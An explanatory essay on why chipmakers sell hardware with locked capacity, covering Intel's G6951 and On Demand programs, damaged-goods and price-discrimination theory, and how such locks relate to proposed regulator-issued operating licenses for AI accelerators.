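# Why chipmakers sell hardware with locked capacity, and what that means for licensing AI chips

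## Locked chips, two kinds of license, and the question

Chipmakers sometimes sell a processor with part of its working circuitry switched off and charge a further fee to switch it on. Intel did this in September 2010 with the Pentium G6951, a low-end desktop processor. According to TechPowerUp's *Intel Wants $50 for Software Unlock of CPU Features* (2010), the chip cost $99, and for another $50 Intel would unlock two features. One was the last of the chip's four megabytes of cache, the fast memory on the chip itself. The other was Hyper-Threading, which lets each of the processor's two cores work on two streams of instructions at once. eWeek reported that the owner ran a small installer program, typed in a key and restarted the computer.

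Goodhead (2010), in *Intel release CPU upgrade cards*, called the move bizarre. Intel's officials said it gave people a choice, since they could now upgrade a computer without hiring a professional. Both descriptions fit the facts, because a buyer content with three megabytes lost nothing, but one who wanted the fourth had to pay to use hardware they already had. *Dormant capacity* is working hardware in a product that stays disabled until the seller enables it.

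People who study AI regulation are now interested in the same technique. The most capable AI systems run on specialized processors called AI accelerators, and several groups of researchers have sketched designs under which such a chip would stop, or slow drastically, unless its owner held a current permission from a regulator. Chipmakers already know how to build a lock, and some have had a business reason to do it. Could that commercial interest fund the regulator's lock, or at least make it familiar enough that buyers would tolerate it? Or would the commercial and regulatory interests conflict? The answer depends on when locking a chip is profitable and who gains when it is.

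### What a chip costs and what a buyer will pay

Chipmakers incur most of the cost of an advanced chip before they sell any. Engineers spend years designing and testing it, and the factory needs a new set of photomasks, the stencils used to print a circuit onto silicon with light. After that, each additional chip takes some silicon, factory time, a package and a test. The cost of making one more unit is the *marginal cost*. A large AI accelerator, with its expensive memory, has a much higher marginal cost than a Pentium, but it too has a large upfront cost and a smaller cost per chip.

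Suppose a firm spends $300 million designing a chip with a marginal cost of $40 and sells three million of them. The design cost comes to $100 per chip, so the firm must charge an average of $140 to break even. If competition pushed the price down to $40, the firm would recover none of its design cost.

How far above $40 the firm can go depends on each buyer's *willingness to pay*, the most that buyer would give for the product. If a video editor would pay up to $250 and a family that mostly sends email would pay up to $110, only the editor buys at $250. At $110 both buy, but the editor pays less than half of what she would have, and the firm falls short of its $140 average. Still, selling to the family at $110 brings in $70 more than the chip cost to make. The firm would like to sell to both at different prices, and selling the same chip in two states is one way to do that.

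Unlocking a part already in the chip has an extremely low marginal cost. Intel had paid for the silicon behind its $50 upgrade by the time the G6951 left the factory, and turning it on took a card with a code and some software.

### Why a chip leaves the factory with parts switched off

Chipmakers often disable part of a chip for reasons unrelated to price, and not every disabled part can be unlocked. A speck of dust can ruin one core or one block of cache and leave the rest sound, and even flawless chips from the same wafer differ in speed and power use. So makers test their chips after manufacture, sort them by defects, speed and power use, and sell the grades as different models, a practice called *binning*. If a chip has one bad core, they can shut that core off and sell the chip as a smaller model instead of throwing it away. Unlocking the core would add no capacity, because it does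 not work.

A maker may also switch off working parts of a chip because it wants a cheaper model in its range. Whether anyone can undo this depends on how the maker did it. Sellers have good reason to make it permanent, for example by blowing fuses (tiny links on the chip that burn open permanently), since an owner who could restore the parts would get the expensive model at the cheaper one's price. From the outside, this is hard to distinguish from binning. When a factory produces more flawless chips than buyers of the top model want, the maker can reduce some to fill orders for the lower model and sell them under the same name as salvaged chips.

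A seller may also disable part of a chip with the intention of enabling it later for a fee. This plan succeeds only if the disabled part works, the seller can enable it after the chip has shipped, and the owner cannot enable it without paying. Of the three reasons for disabling part of a chip, this is the only one that calls for a lock.

Two Intel Pentiums show the difference. TechPowerUp described the G6951 as almost identical to the G6950, and both had a megabyte of cache disabled. The disabled megabyte in a G6950 might have been faulty or fine, and its owner had no way to know. In a G6951 it had to work, because Intel was selling the means to turn it on. An upgradeable model therefore uses up good chips, whereas Intel could still sell chips with a faulty fourth megabyte as G6950s.

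Intel's larger attempt at selling parts later was Intel On Demand, for its Xeon server processors. Intel offers it on the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable chips, mainly for accelerators, here meaning blocks of circuitry inside an ordinary processor that each do one job, such as moving data or balancing load between cores. According to Computing's *Intel introduces pay-as-you-go server chip service*, Intel's reason for not selling them all switched on was that very few customers would need every block at once, since they suit different kinds of work, but a customer whose business changed might come to need one. Intel's officials also claimed, according to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023), that the arrangement lowers what a customer pays for the silicon before new servers go into use. That is hard to check, because Intel had not published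 prices.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs* noted that the software would have to check which features each processor physically supports, and that some models might never gain certain features, whatever their owners paid.

### Commercial, operating and export licenses

The word "license" covers three different things in this field, and arguments go wrong when they run together.

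A *commercial license* is a digital permission, sold by the vendor, that unlocks a feature or some capacity of a product. The key for the G6951 was one. With Intel On Demand, certain capabilities of the processor stay disabled without a certificate from Intel, as LWN explained before the launch. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes the steps for a Lenovo server. The customer downloads an activation key, uploads it to the machine and installs it on a processor, which Lenovo's tools identify by its own number. The license covers only that processor.

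An *operating license* is a digital permission, issued or required by a regulator, without which an AI chip stops or slows down. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes it as a license key that someone must renew periodically for the chip to keep working. The key may come from the manufacturer or from a regulator, but in either case the license rests on public authority, not on a sale as a commercial license does. Examples so far exist only on paper. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, gives a sample license that allows one particular chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, a clock cycle being one tick of the pulse that keeps a chip's circuits in step. At two billion ticks a second, the license would last a little under six days of continuous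 use. The hardware to enforce such a license against a determined owner is still some way off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty mechanisms for feasibility and put off-switches built into the chip among those that need research and development.

An *export license* is a government's legal permission to ship a product abroad. It is a document, and the chip does not check for it. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that under the Biden administration's rules, Tesla's D1 chip and three Tachyum processors might need a full license for export to China, while thirteen of Intel's Xeons appeared to qualify for a lighter procedure. A company that wanted to send one of those Xeons to China would have dealt with the US government over the shipment. If Intel sold that model with locked features, the owner would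 have dealt with Intel over those, and neither permission would have affected the other.

Operating licenses are one proposed way to enforce export licenses, which cannot technically restrict a chip once it has crossed the border. Ansari points out that export controls assume that someone can verify who uses a chip, and for what, after the sale, but do not provide a way to do it. CNAS suggests loading an early version of operating licenses onto chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling, and tying it to the terms of the export license. If a reseller then passed a chip on illegally, the chip would run until its current operating license expired, and the regulator would not issue another.

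### Offline licensing in its simplest form

Most of the proposals share one scheme, *offline licensing*, in which the chip itself checks a signed operating license for a limited amount of use and needs no network connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into a license, a meter and a throttling action, following a 2024 design that Kulp published with other colleagues.

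The license is a small file. In Petrie's version, it contains a serial number, the device number of the chip it is for, and the number of clock cycles that chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not forge them. When the chip starts up, it looks for a license that has a valid signature, its own device number, and a serial number higher than that of any license it has used before. The serial number check prevents an owner from reusing a license.

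If the license passes, the chip records the license's serial number and adds the allowance to the meter, which counts down as the chip runs. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a meter could count, including energy and the amount of data moved to and from memory. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them and because they track time in use, which is easy to write a rule about.

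Throttling begins when the count reaches zero. In Petrie's design, the chip halts until it has a new license. A milder option is to let it run at a reduced level, and Ansari reports that the RAND Corporation's version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its computing performance. Both designs depend on firmware (the chip's built-in control software) that the owner cannot replace and memory that the owner cannot rewrite.

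Because the scheme works offline, it suits data centers that keep their machines off the internet for security. The owner can collect the device numbers, email them to the regulator, and load the returned files by hand. But the regulator can't shut a chip down remotely. It can only decline to issue the next license, and the chip keeps working until its current budget runs out. Petrie's sample budget lasts less than a week. A budget sixty times as large would last most of a year, which would reduce the owner's paperwork but could delay the effect of a refusal by just as long.

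### Intel On Demand as a precedent

Writers on AI governance have noticed the resemblance to what Intel sold. O'Gara and colleagues give Intel On Demand as an example of a licensing system that a company has already deployed commercially. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should be able to halt dangerous training runs, calls it "a real-world precedent" for offline licensing. According to Ansari, RAND's researchers also likened their scheme to Intel On Demand, which they regarded as commercially viable. That judgment now looks doubtful if Intel has dropped the program, as Tom's Hardware concluded in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* after the program's public code was archived in November 2025.

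Intel On Demand is a real but partial engineering precedent. Intel shipped processors that check a signed permission before they enable a feature, which matches the license part of the scheme. The rest fits less well. Under On Demand's activation model, the customer paid once for a feature and kept it, so there was no budget to use up and nothing for Intel to withhold later. The consumption model did measure use, but in order to bill for it. A Xeon whose owner bought nothing extra also still worked, just without a few accelerators, whereas an AI chip without its operating license would be close to useless.

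The precedent is also supposed to show that industry will build such things, which is more an economic claim than a technical one. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that adapting Intel's approach to AI chips would depend on manufacturers including the capability in future hardware, which would probably take regulation or a treaty. Intel needed no treaty to lock its Xeons because it expected to make money from doing so. Whether the maker of an AI accelerator could expect the same depends on what its customers would pay for the whole chip and for part of one.

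## How a seller gets buyers to sort themselves by price

Suppose a chipmaker sells an AI accelerator that costs $1,000 to make, and 200 customers want one each. The chip is worth $10,000 to 100 of them, the high-value buyers, and $5,000 to the other 100, the low-value buyers. At a price of $10,000, only the high-value buyers buy, and the chipmaker earns $9,000 on each of 100 chips, or $900,000. At $5,000, everyone buys, but the margin falls to $4,000 and the profit to $800,000. Any price in between is less profitable than $10,000 because it lowers the margin without attracting more buyers.

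So the best single price turns away 100 customers who would each have paid $4,000 more than their chip cost to make. If the chipmaker could tell the groups apart, it would charge each buyer what the chip was worth to them and make $1.3 million. Usually it can't, and the high-value buyers have good reason not to reveal how much they would pay. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) analyzes this problem for a monopolist who knows how tastes vary across the market but cannot tell buyers apart before a sale.

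### Three degrees of price discrimination

*Price discrimination* means charging buyers prices that differ by more than the costs of serving them do. Economists traditionally divide it into three degrees, according to what the seller can observe about buyers.

In first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination, the seller knows each buyer's willingness to pay and charges that amount. The $1.3 million above is the first-degree profit. This kind of pricing is mostly a benchmark, though a salesperson haggling over a large order is attempting something similar.

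In third-degree price discrimination, the seller knows only which group a buyer belongs to and sets a price for each group, as with student and senior discounts. A chipmaker could charge universities less if most of them placed a low value on its chips.

In second-degree price discrimination, the seller can't observe anything useful about individual buyers, so it makes everyone the same set of offers, and buyers sort themselves by which one they choose. Quantity discounts work this way, and so do cheap airline tickets with restrictions. McAfee (2006), in *£ecture$ on Pri¢ing*, finds the numbering hard to remember because the second degree does not lie between the first and third. He prefers to call discrimination *direct* when the price depends on who the buyer is, and *indirect* when it depends on which offer the buyer picks.

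Sorting buyers by price requires market power. If a rival sold an equally good accelerator for $5,000, nobody would pay $10,000, however much the chip was worth to them. It also requires buyers who value the chip differently, since a seller whose customers all valued it at $5,000 would charge everyone $5,000.

The seller must also keep buyers who get a discount from reselling to those who don't. A university that paid $5,000 for a full chip could sell it to a high-value buyer for $7,500, and both would gain. Before long the chipmaker would be selling most of its chips at the university price. McAfee lists ways sellers discourage this, such as voiding the warranty on resale, banning resale by contract or making tickets non-transferable. Another is to sell the low-price customers a different product.

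That last method holds up well against resale, which the seller in Mussa and Rosen's model cannot prevent. If every full chip sells at the full price, nobody has a cheap one to resell. A low-value buyer could resell a cut-down chip, but the high-value buyer could already have bought one from the maker. The remaining danger is that an owner unlocks a cheap chip without paying or uses one commercial license on several chips. Intel On Demand guarded against the second by limiting each license to a single processor.

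### The two constraints

Suppose the chipmaker adds a cut-down version, the same chip with part of its capacity switched off. It still costs $1,000 to make. The high-value buyers would pay $4,000 for it and the low-value buyers $3,500. *Versioning* means offering several qualities of a product so that buyers' choices reveal how much they will pay.

The prices have to satisfy two constraints. Under the *participation constraint*, each buyer must do at least as well by buying as by walking away. Under the *self-selection constraint*, each buyer must do at least as well with the version meant for them as with the other one. (McAfee uses the economists' names, individual rationality and incentive compatibility.)

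The obvious prices, $10,000 for the full chip and $3,500 for the cut-down one, satisfy the participation constraint for everybody but fail on self-selection. A high-value buyer gains nothing by paying $10,000 for a full chip worth $10,000 to them, but gains $500 by paying $3,500 for a cut-down chip worth $4,000 to them. All 200 customers therefore buy the cut-down chip, and the chipmaker makes $500,000, far less than it would have made without introducing that chip.

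To keep the high-value buyers on the full chip, the chipmaker must leave them at least the $500 they could get by trading down. If P is the price of the full chip, then

10,000 − P ≥ 4,000 − 3,500, so P ≤ 9,500.

When the full chip is priced at $9,500, a high-value buyer gains $500 from either chip, so a cautious seller would take off a few dollars more to break the tie. The low-value buyers won't buy the full chip, because it is worth only $5,000 to them. The chipmaker makes $8,500 on each of 100 full chips and $2,500 on each of 100 cut-down chips, for a total of $1.1 million. Compared with selling only the full chip at $10,000, it gives up $50,000 in discounts to the high-value buyers and gains $250,000 from the low-value buyers, who would otherwise have bought nothing.

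If the seller raised the price of the cut-down chip, it could charge more for the full chip, but the low-value buyers would leave. If it lowered the price, it would lose money on both chips, because every dollar off the cut-down chip forces a dollar off the full one. So only two of the four conditions (two for each group of buyers) determine the prices. Low-value buyers pay all that the cut-down chip is worth to them, and high-value buyers pay the most the seller can charge without them switching to it.

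Versioning still earns the seller $200,000 less than perfect price discrimination would. High-value buyers keep $50,000 of that through their $500 discounts. The other $150,000 is lost because each low-value buyer gets a chip worth $3,500 to them instead of the full chip, which would be worth $5,000 to them and cost no more to make.

The chipmaker can charge the same prices by selling everyone the cut-down chip for $3,500 and then offering to unlock the rest for $6,000. Unlocking is worth $6,000 to a high-value buyer and $1,500 to a low-value one, so only high-value buyers pay for it. Any upgrade price above $1,500 and up to $6,000 would sort the buyers this way, so the chipmaker charges $6,000. The $50 commercial license for Intel's G6951 was an upgrade price of this sort.

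The result depends heavily on how accurately the seller estimates what buyers would pay for the cheap version. Suppose the high-value buyers would actually pay $4,500 for the cut-down chip. They would gain $1,000 by buying it and only $500 by buying the full chip, so they would all trade down and profit would fall to $500,000. Pricing the full chip too low costs the chipmaker much less. At $9,000, it still makes $1.05 million. A seller unsure of what its customers would pay therefore has good reason to charge less for the full chip, or to make the cheap version clearly unattractive to high-value buyers.

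### Why the cheap version is so poor

The chipmaker also chooses the depth of the cut, which has been fixed so far. Each row of the table shows a different depth, with the cut-down chip priced at what it is worth to a low-value buyer and the full chip priced as high as the self-selection constraint allows.

| Depth of the cut | Cut-down chip's worth to a high-value buyer | Its worth to a low-value buyer, and its price | Price of the full chip | Profit |
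|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $800,000 |
| Light | $7,000 | $4,500 | $7,500 | $1,000,000 |
| As in the example | $4,000 | $3,500 | $9,500 | $1,100,000 |
| Deeper | $3,600 | $3,400 | $9,800 | $1,120,000 |
| Very deep | $2,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

Every chip in the table costs $1,000 to make, so cutting a chip's capacity saves no money. The chipmaker cuts the cheap chip's capacity so that it can charge more for the full one. With the deeper cut, it earns $100 less on each cheap chip than in the example and $300 more on each full one. The very deep cut goes too far, because the chipmaker gives up another $1,400 on each cheap chip to gain another $200 on each full one.

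Mussa and Rosen worked this out in general. In their model a buyer with taste θ would pay θq for a product of quality q, and a product of higher quality costs more to make, with each further step costing more than the last. Write C′(q) for the cost of a little more quality, and let there be n₁ buyers with the lower taste θ₁ and n₂ buyers with the higher taste θ₂. The monopolist then sets the two qualities so that

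C′(top quality) = θ₂

C′(lower quality) = θ₁ − (n₂ / n₁)(θ₂ − θ₁).

The seller adds quality to the top version until a little more would cost exactly what the buyer would pay for it, as would happen under competition. Competition would also set the cheap version's quality where C′ = θ₁. The monopolist sets C′ below θ₁, because every improvement to the cheap version makes it more attractive to high-value buyers and forces a cut in the top price. The reduction in C′ grows with the number of high-value buyers and with the gap in tastes. If low-value buyers are scarce enough, the seller does best to drop the cheap version and not serve them.

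The seller has no reason to degrade the top version, because no buyer trades down to it. The seller can charge high-value buyers the full value of any improvement to it without lowering any other price.

*Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) studies the same problem, mainly through quantity discounts, and extends it to any number of buyer types. Only the buyers with the highest demand get the efficient amount, and everyone else gets less. The paper also shows that the seller only has to keep each type from preferring the offer just below its own, because that also keeps it from preferring any of the others.

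These results assume what economists call single crossing, meaning that buyers who value the product more also value each improvement more. This holds in the chip example, where unlocking is worth $6,000 to one group and $1,500 to the other. It is less likely to hold when the locked part is a specialized feature. If Intel was right that few On Demand customers needed every block, a customer who values server chips highly may have no use for a particular locked block, and charging a high price for that block will not separate out the customers with the most to spend.

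A second assumption, that each customer buys only one unit, matters at least as much for chips. Mussa and Rosen warned that some of their stronger conclusions might fail if buyers could trade quality against quantity. In the example, two cut-down accelerators cost $7,000. If the pair were worth $8,000 to a high-value buyer, that buyer would gain $1,000 by choosing them, and the seller would have to cut the price of the full chip to $9,000 to match that. The size of this effect depends on how well several weak chips can replace a strong one.

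### Information goods, and how far a chip resembles them

The idea became popular in business through goods that need almost no manufacturing. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) explains that information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce, so it makes little sense to base its price on cost, and sellers look instead at what each customer will pay. At the time, PAWWS Financial Network charged $8.95 a month for a portfolio service that used stock prices 20 minutes old and $50 a month for one with live prices. Wolfram Research had once sold students a version of Mathematica, its mathematics program, that didn't use the computer's floating-point coprocessor (a chip for fast arithmetic). The student version cost a little over $100, and the full-speed professional version cost more than $500. The students already owned the coprocessor, just as G6951 buyers owned their locked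 cache.

Varian traced the practice back to the railways, quoting the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit on companies that ran third-class carriages without roofs, although a roof would have cost little. Dupuit wrote that a company did this to the poor "not because it wants to hurt them, but to frighten the rich" who might otherwise have traveled third class.

Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, a set of notes to their book *Information Rules*, gave an example that has the same structure as the accelerator one but no cost per copy. Forty impatient customers would pay $100 for information now or $40 for it later, and sixty patient ones would pay $50 or $30. The best single price is $50, which brings in $5,000. If the seller offers a delayed version at $30, the immediate one can cost no more than $90, or the impatient customers would buy the delayed one instead. Together the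 two versions bring in $5,400. Perfect discrimination would bring in $7,000. The gain from versioning is modest partly because the seller was already serving everyone at the single price.

Varian advised producers to design for the top of the market first and then remove features to make the cheaper versions. He also doubted that buyers always choose as rationally as the theory assumes. In an experiment he cites, Simonson and Tversky offered one group a choice between a $109.99 Emerson microwave oven and a $179.99 Panasonic, and 43 percent chose the Panasonic. When a second group could also choose a better Panasonic at $199.99, 60 percent chose the $179.99 model, apparently because it now looked like a sensible compromise. Varian concluded that a seller with no other information might do well to offer three versions.

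Like software, a locked chip has a large upfront cost, and switching off part of it costs little. In *Screening in digital monopolies*, Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) analyze such a seller, who builds the best version and then damages copies of it for free. They find a weaker form of Mussa and Rosen's result about the top version. High-value buyers still get the best version that exists, but the seller builds a poorer one than would be efficient because it cannot collect the full value that an improvement would have for all buyers.

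The accelerator example shows why. Suppose the chipmaker could spend $120,000 designing a feature worth $1,000 to each high-value buyer and $400 to each low-value buyer. If every buyer got the feature, it would be worth $140,000 in total, which is more than it costs to design. If the chipmaker puts it only in the full chip, it can collect $100,000. If it puts the feature in both versions, it can raise the cut-down chip's price by $400. But the cut-down chip also becomes more attractive to high-value buyers, so the full chip's price can rise by only $400 too, and the chipmaker collects $80,000. Both amounts are less than the design cost, so the chipmaker leaves the feature out.

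Each copy of a chip costs far more to make than a copy of software. A software company can give a limited version to a million people for almost nothing, but a locked accelerator uses the same silicon, memory and packaging as an unlocked one. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* (Bhargava and Choudhary, 2008) defines information goods broadly enough to include locked chips, since it requires that every version have the same unit cost but not that the cost be zero. A smaller chip that costs less to make does not qualify.

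The unit cost still matters, and so does the cost of running the product. *Cost Drivers of Versioning* found that buyers' cost of using a product affects a monopolist's versioning in the same way as the monopolist's own marginal cost. If each accelerator, locked or not, used $500 of electricity over its life, every customer would pay $500 less for it. That would reduce the chipmaker's profit as much as a $500 rise in manufacturing cost.

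With a marginal cost of $1,000 per chip, versioning earns the chipmaker $200,000 more than selling only the full chip. Each $100 increase in that cost reduces the advantage by $10,000, because versioning means making 200 chips instead of 100. The advantage disappears at $3,000 a chip, and above that the profit from low-value customers no longer covers the discount given to the others. This assumes that the chipmaker can make as many chips as it likes. If it cannot, a locked chip may also replace a full one that it could have sold for $10,000.

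## When it pays to sell a deliberately weakened product

The cut-down accelerator in the example sells for less than the full one, though both cost $1,000 to make. Economists call such a product a *damaged good*, a version that the seller has made worse on purpose, at no saving in cost, to sell it cheaply without drawing buyers from the full version. In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) found many examples of the practice and argued that it can leave everyone better off.

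A damaged good has a marginal cost at least as high as that of the full version. A processor designed with half as many cores doesn't fit this definition, because it takes less silicon, and some buyers would choose it even if every seller priced at cost. A competitive market would not offer a damaged good, because a rival could sell the full version at the same price. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, concludes that selling a damaged good at a discount is definitely price discrimination. Design costs don't affect this conclusion. One of his examples is Vegas Movie Studio+DVD, a video program that sold for $129.99, or $179.99 with extra features. The extra features may have cost more to write, but a copy of either edition was a disc and a manual.

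A binned chip is a damaged good if it was flawless and the maker cut it down to a lower model. A chip sold as that same model because it has a faulty core is not a damaged good, since the maker never had a full chip to sell in its place.

### The slow printer and the 486SX

The most famous damaged good is IBM's LaserPrinter E, a much cheaper version of the LaserPrinter that ran at half the speed. In October 1989 IBM (1989) announced the original, which printed up to 10 pages a minute, and the E followed in 1990. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), a lecturer's blog post, PC Magazine discovered that the two printers were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. So the worse printer cost slightly more to make. The post retells the case from Deneckere and McAfee's article, so it is not independent confirmation. IBM's notices support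 part of the story. The 1989 announcement gives the full printer's speed, and in March 1990 IBM (1990) offered owners of either model the same add-ons for PostScript, a language for describing printed pages.

Intel's 486SX is a messier case. The original 486, introduced in 1989, had a built-in coprocessor for floating-point arithmetic. Most programs, such as word processors and databases, had little use for it, but computer-aided design software ran far faster with it. The first revisions of the 486SX were practically the same chip with the coprocessor disabled. Some users believed Intel was getting rid of chips whose coprocessors had failed, while others thought many of the disabled coprocessors worked. Both could be true, and owners couldn't tell which kind of chip they had. A 486SX was a damaged good only if its disabled coprocessor worked. A version made without that circuitry would not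 have been one, because it would have been cheaper to make.

The owner could not switch the coprocessor back on, either. Intel sold an upgrade called the 487SX, a complete 486 in a slightly different package, which went into a second socket and shut off the original processor. Intel therefore had to make a second chip for every upgrade it sold, and the owner had two processors but used only one. According to OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia*, one of the standard pins turned off the old processor. The 487SX's extra pin, which popular accounts say did this, only kept people from inserting the chip the wrong way round.

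Teachers have since collected odder examples. Rasmusen's course notes *Price Discrimination* (2002) list the Sony MiniDisc, educational software and denture plastic among the topics to discuss alongside Deneckere and McAfee's article. McAfee describes two Sharp DVD players that differed mainly in that the cheaper one's remote control had a plastic cover hiding the button needed to play European discs. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover to reach the button.

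McAfee also tested a rumor that FedEx deliberately holds back second-day packages. In March 2006 he sent a next-day and a second-day package from Pasadena to each of four destinations. FedEx's tracking records showed that three of the four second-day packages sat in Los Angeles for a day and then traveled in one day. He called the results mixed, and eight packages are too few to show that FedEx has such a policy.

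### McAfee's condition

Sellers with market power do not always gain from damaging their goods. McAfee worked out when they do, for a seller whose customers each buy at most one unit. Let *v* be what the full version is worth to a buyer, λ(*v*) what the weakened version is worth to the same buyer, and *c* the marginal cost of either. Buyers who value the full version more also value the weakened one at least as much, but for each extra dollar of *v*, λ(*v*) rises by less than a dollar. The condition concerns the ratio

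(λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*).

The denominator is the gain from making a full unit for this buyer (its value to them minus its cost), and the numerator is the gain from making a weakened one. So the ratio is the share of the gain that remains after the product is weakened. If the ratio rises with *v*, the seller earns most by selling one version. If it is falling at the price a one-version seller would choose, selling two versions earns more.

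Suppose a seller offers only the full version, at its most profitable price, *p*, and each unit costs *c* to make. Lowering the price by a dollar would bring in *n* new buyers, each adding *p* − *c* in profit, but would lose a dollar on each of the *N* existing buyers. At the most profitable price, the gain equals the loss, so *N* = *n*(*p* − *c*).

Now the seller tries reaching the same *n* buyers with a weakened version instead. Each of them pays about λ(*p*), which brings in *n*(λ(*p*) − *c*). But the price of the weakened version has to fall a little below λ(*p*) to reach them. The fall is λ′(*p*), the amount by which the weakened version's worth changes when *v* changes by a dollar. The price of the full version must fall by the same amount, or some existing buyers will trade down. That costs *N*λ′(*p*), which equals *n*(*p* − *c*)λ′(*p*). So the weakened version pays if

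λ(*p*) − *c* > λ′(*p*)(*p* − *c*),

and this inequality holds exactly when the ratio is falling at *p*. The number of buyers at each value has dropped out, except that it helps to determine *p*.

In the accelerator example, high-value buyers would pay up to $10,000 for the full chip and $4,000 for the cut-down chip, so their ratio is 3,000/9,000, or 0.33. The ratio for low-value buyers is 2,500/4,000, or 0.625. The cut destroys two thirds of the gain from serving a high-value buyer but just over a third of the gain from serving a low-value one. Selling two versions should therefore be more profitable, and it is, earning $1.1 million against $900,000 for one version.

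McAfee's result assumes that buyers' values are spread smoothly over a range. With only two groups, the number of buyers in each also matters. If there were more than five high-value buyers for every low-value one, the $500 discounts would cost the chipmaker more than it earned from the cut-down chips, even though the ratios would be the same.

### When everyone loses the same share

Suppose instead that every buyer values the cut-down chip at 60 percent of the full one, or $6,000 for a high-value buyer and $3,000 for a low-value one. A high-value buyer could gain $3,000 by buying the cut-down chip at $3,000, so the chipmaker can charge at most $7,000 for the full chip. It earns $6,000 on each of 100 full chips and $2,000 on each of 100 cut-down chips, or $800,000 in total, but would earn $900,000 by selling only the full chip at $10,000. The ratio is now 0.56 for high-value buyers and 0.50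 for low-value buyers, so it rises with *v*, and McAfee's condition again gives the right answer.

Selling both versions fails because the revenue is a weighted average of what two single-price strategies would bring in. It equals 60 percent of the revenue from selling the full chip to everyone at $5,000, plus 40 percent of the revenue from selling it only to high-value buyers at $10,000. That average can't exceed the larger of the two. Here each strategy would bring in $1 million, so selling both versions does too, but the chipmaker has to make 200 chips instead of the 100 it would need to sell only to high-value buyers.

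In Mussa and Rosen's model, buyers have proportional tastes of this kind, but the monopolist still sells several qualities because the lower ones cost less to make. McAfee shows that without that saving, it would sell only one.

Locking a feature that every buyer values equally is even less profitable. If the feature were worth $1,500 to everyone, the cut-down chip would be worth $8,500 to high-value buyers and $3,500 to the others. The chipmaker could then charge no more than $5,000 for the full chip, and its profit would be $650,000.

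In *When Is Price Discrimination Profitable?*, Anderson and Dana (2009) make the comparison in terms of upgrades, using a more general model that includes upgrades that cost money to provide. Surplus is what the buyer would pay minus what the product costs the firm. Price discrimination is profitable when an upgrade raises surplus by a larger percentage for buyers with a higher willingness to pay. In the original example, unlocking the chip raises surplus from $3,000 to $9,000 for a high-value buyer, an increase of 200 percent, and from $2,500 to $4,000 for a low-value buyer, an increase of 60 percent. In the proportional case, the increases are 80 percent for the high-value buyer and 100 percent for the low-value buyer, so the condition fails. According to a summary on the website of Northwestern's Kellogg School, Anderson and Dana claim that price discrimination is profitable "if and only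 if" the condition holds, but the journal abstract calls it "an important condition." The second wording is safer for a market with a few distinct groups, where the number of buyers in each group also matters.

### Dividing the buyers, and the ideal cut

McAfee also gives rules for how many of each version to sell, based on *marginal revenue*, which is what one more sale adds to total revenue after the price cut needed to make it. Starting with the buyers willing to pay the most, the seller should sell the full version until the marginal revenues of the two versions are equal, then sell the weakened version until its marginal revenue equals the marginal cost.

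In another invented market, a chipmaker faces 1,000 buyers whose values for a full chip are spread evenly from $2,000 to $12,000, so there is one buyer every $10. Either version costs $1,000 to make, and each buyer values a cut-down chip at $1,000 plus half their value for a full one. To sell one more full chip, to a buyer who values it at *v*, the chipmaker must lower the price by $10 for every buyer with a higher value, which makes the marginal revenue 2*v* − 12,000. For the cut-down chip, the price has to fall by only $5, and the marginal revenue is *v* − 5,000.

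Setting the second expression equal to $1,000 gives *v* = $6,000, and setting the two expressions equal to each other gives *v* = $7,000. The 500 buyers above $7,000 therefore get full chips, and the 100 between $6,000 and $7,000 get cut-down ones. Pricing the full chips at $6,500 and the cut-down ones at $4,000 produces this split. Profit is about $3.05 million, compared with $3.025 million from selling only full chips at their best single price, also $6,500. Selling two versions is more profitable, as expected from the falling ratio, but the gain is under 1 percent, which would hardly cover the cost of running two product lines.

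If the marginal cost rose to $1,500, the chipmaker would sell the cut-down chip to buyers who value the full chip at between $6,500 and $7,000, instead of between $6,000 and $7,000. Buyers who value it at more than $7,000 would still get the full chip. McAfee found it remarkable that, when a seller offers both versions, the number of full units it sells does not depend on what they cost to make. But a high enough cost can eliminate the weakened version. At a marginal cost of $2,000, the lower limit also reaches $7,000, so the chipmaker stops selling the cut-down chip.

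The kind of damage matters as much as the number of units. McAfee calls the damage a crimp and shows that the seller earns more with a crimp that gives the weakened version a higher marginal revenue. The ideal crimp would leave the product's value to low-value buyers unchanged and reduce its value to high-value buyers to the same level. In the accelerator example, the weakened chip would be worth $5,000 to both groups. The chipmaker could then charge $5,000 for that chip and $10,000 for the full one without anyone trading down, and it would make $1.3 million, the same as under perfect price discrimination.

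Some real restrictions come close. American airlines used to require passengers on discount fares to stay over a Saturday night, which hardly bothered vacationers but kept business travelers from their families on weekends. Similarly, McAfee thought Windows XP Home was well designed because the features Microsoft left out were mostly useful on corporate networks. Office 2003 made less sense to him, because its cheapest retail edition, at $399, included the spreadsheet and presentation programs that home users needed least but not Publisher, which they might have used for school announcements.

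On this view, even a grocery coupon is a way of weakening a product, because it adds a chore to the cheaper version, and the chore is a greater burden for people whose time is worth more.

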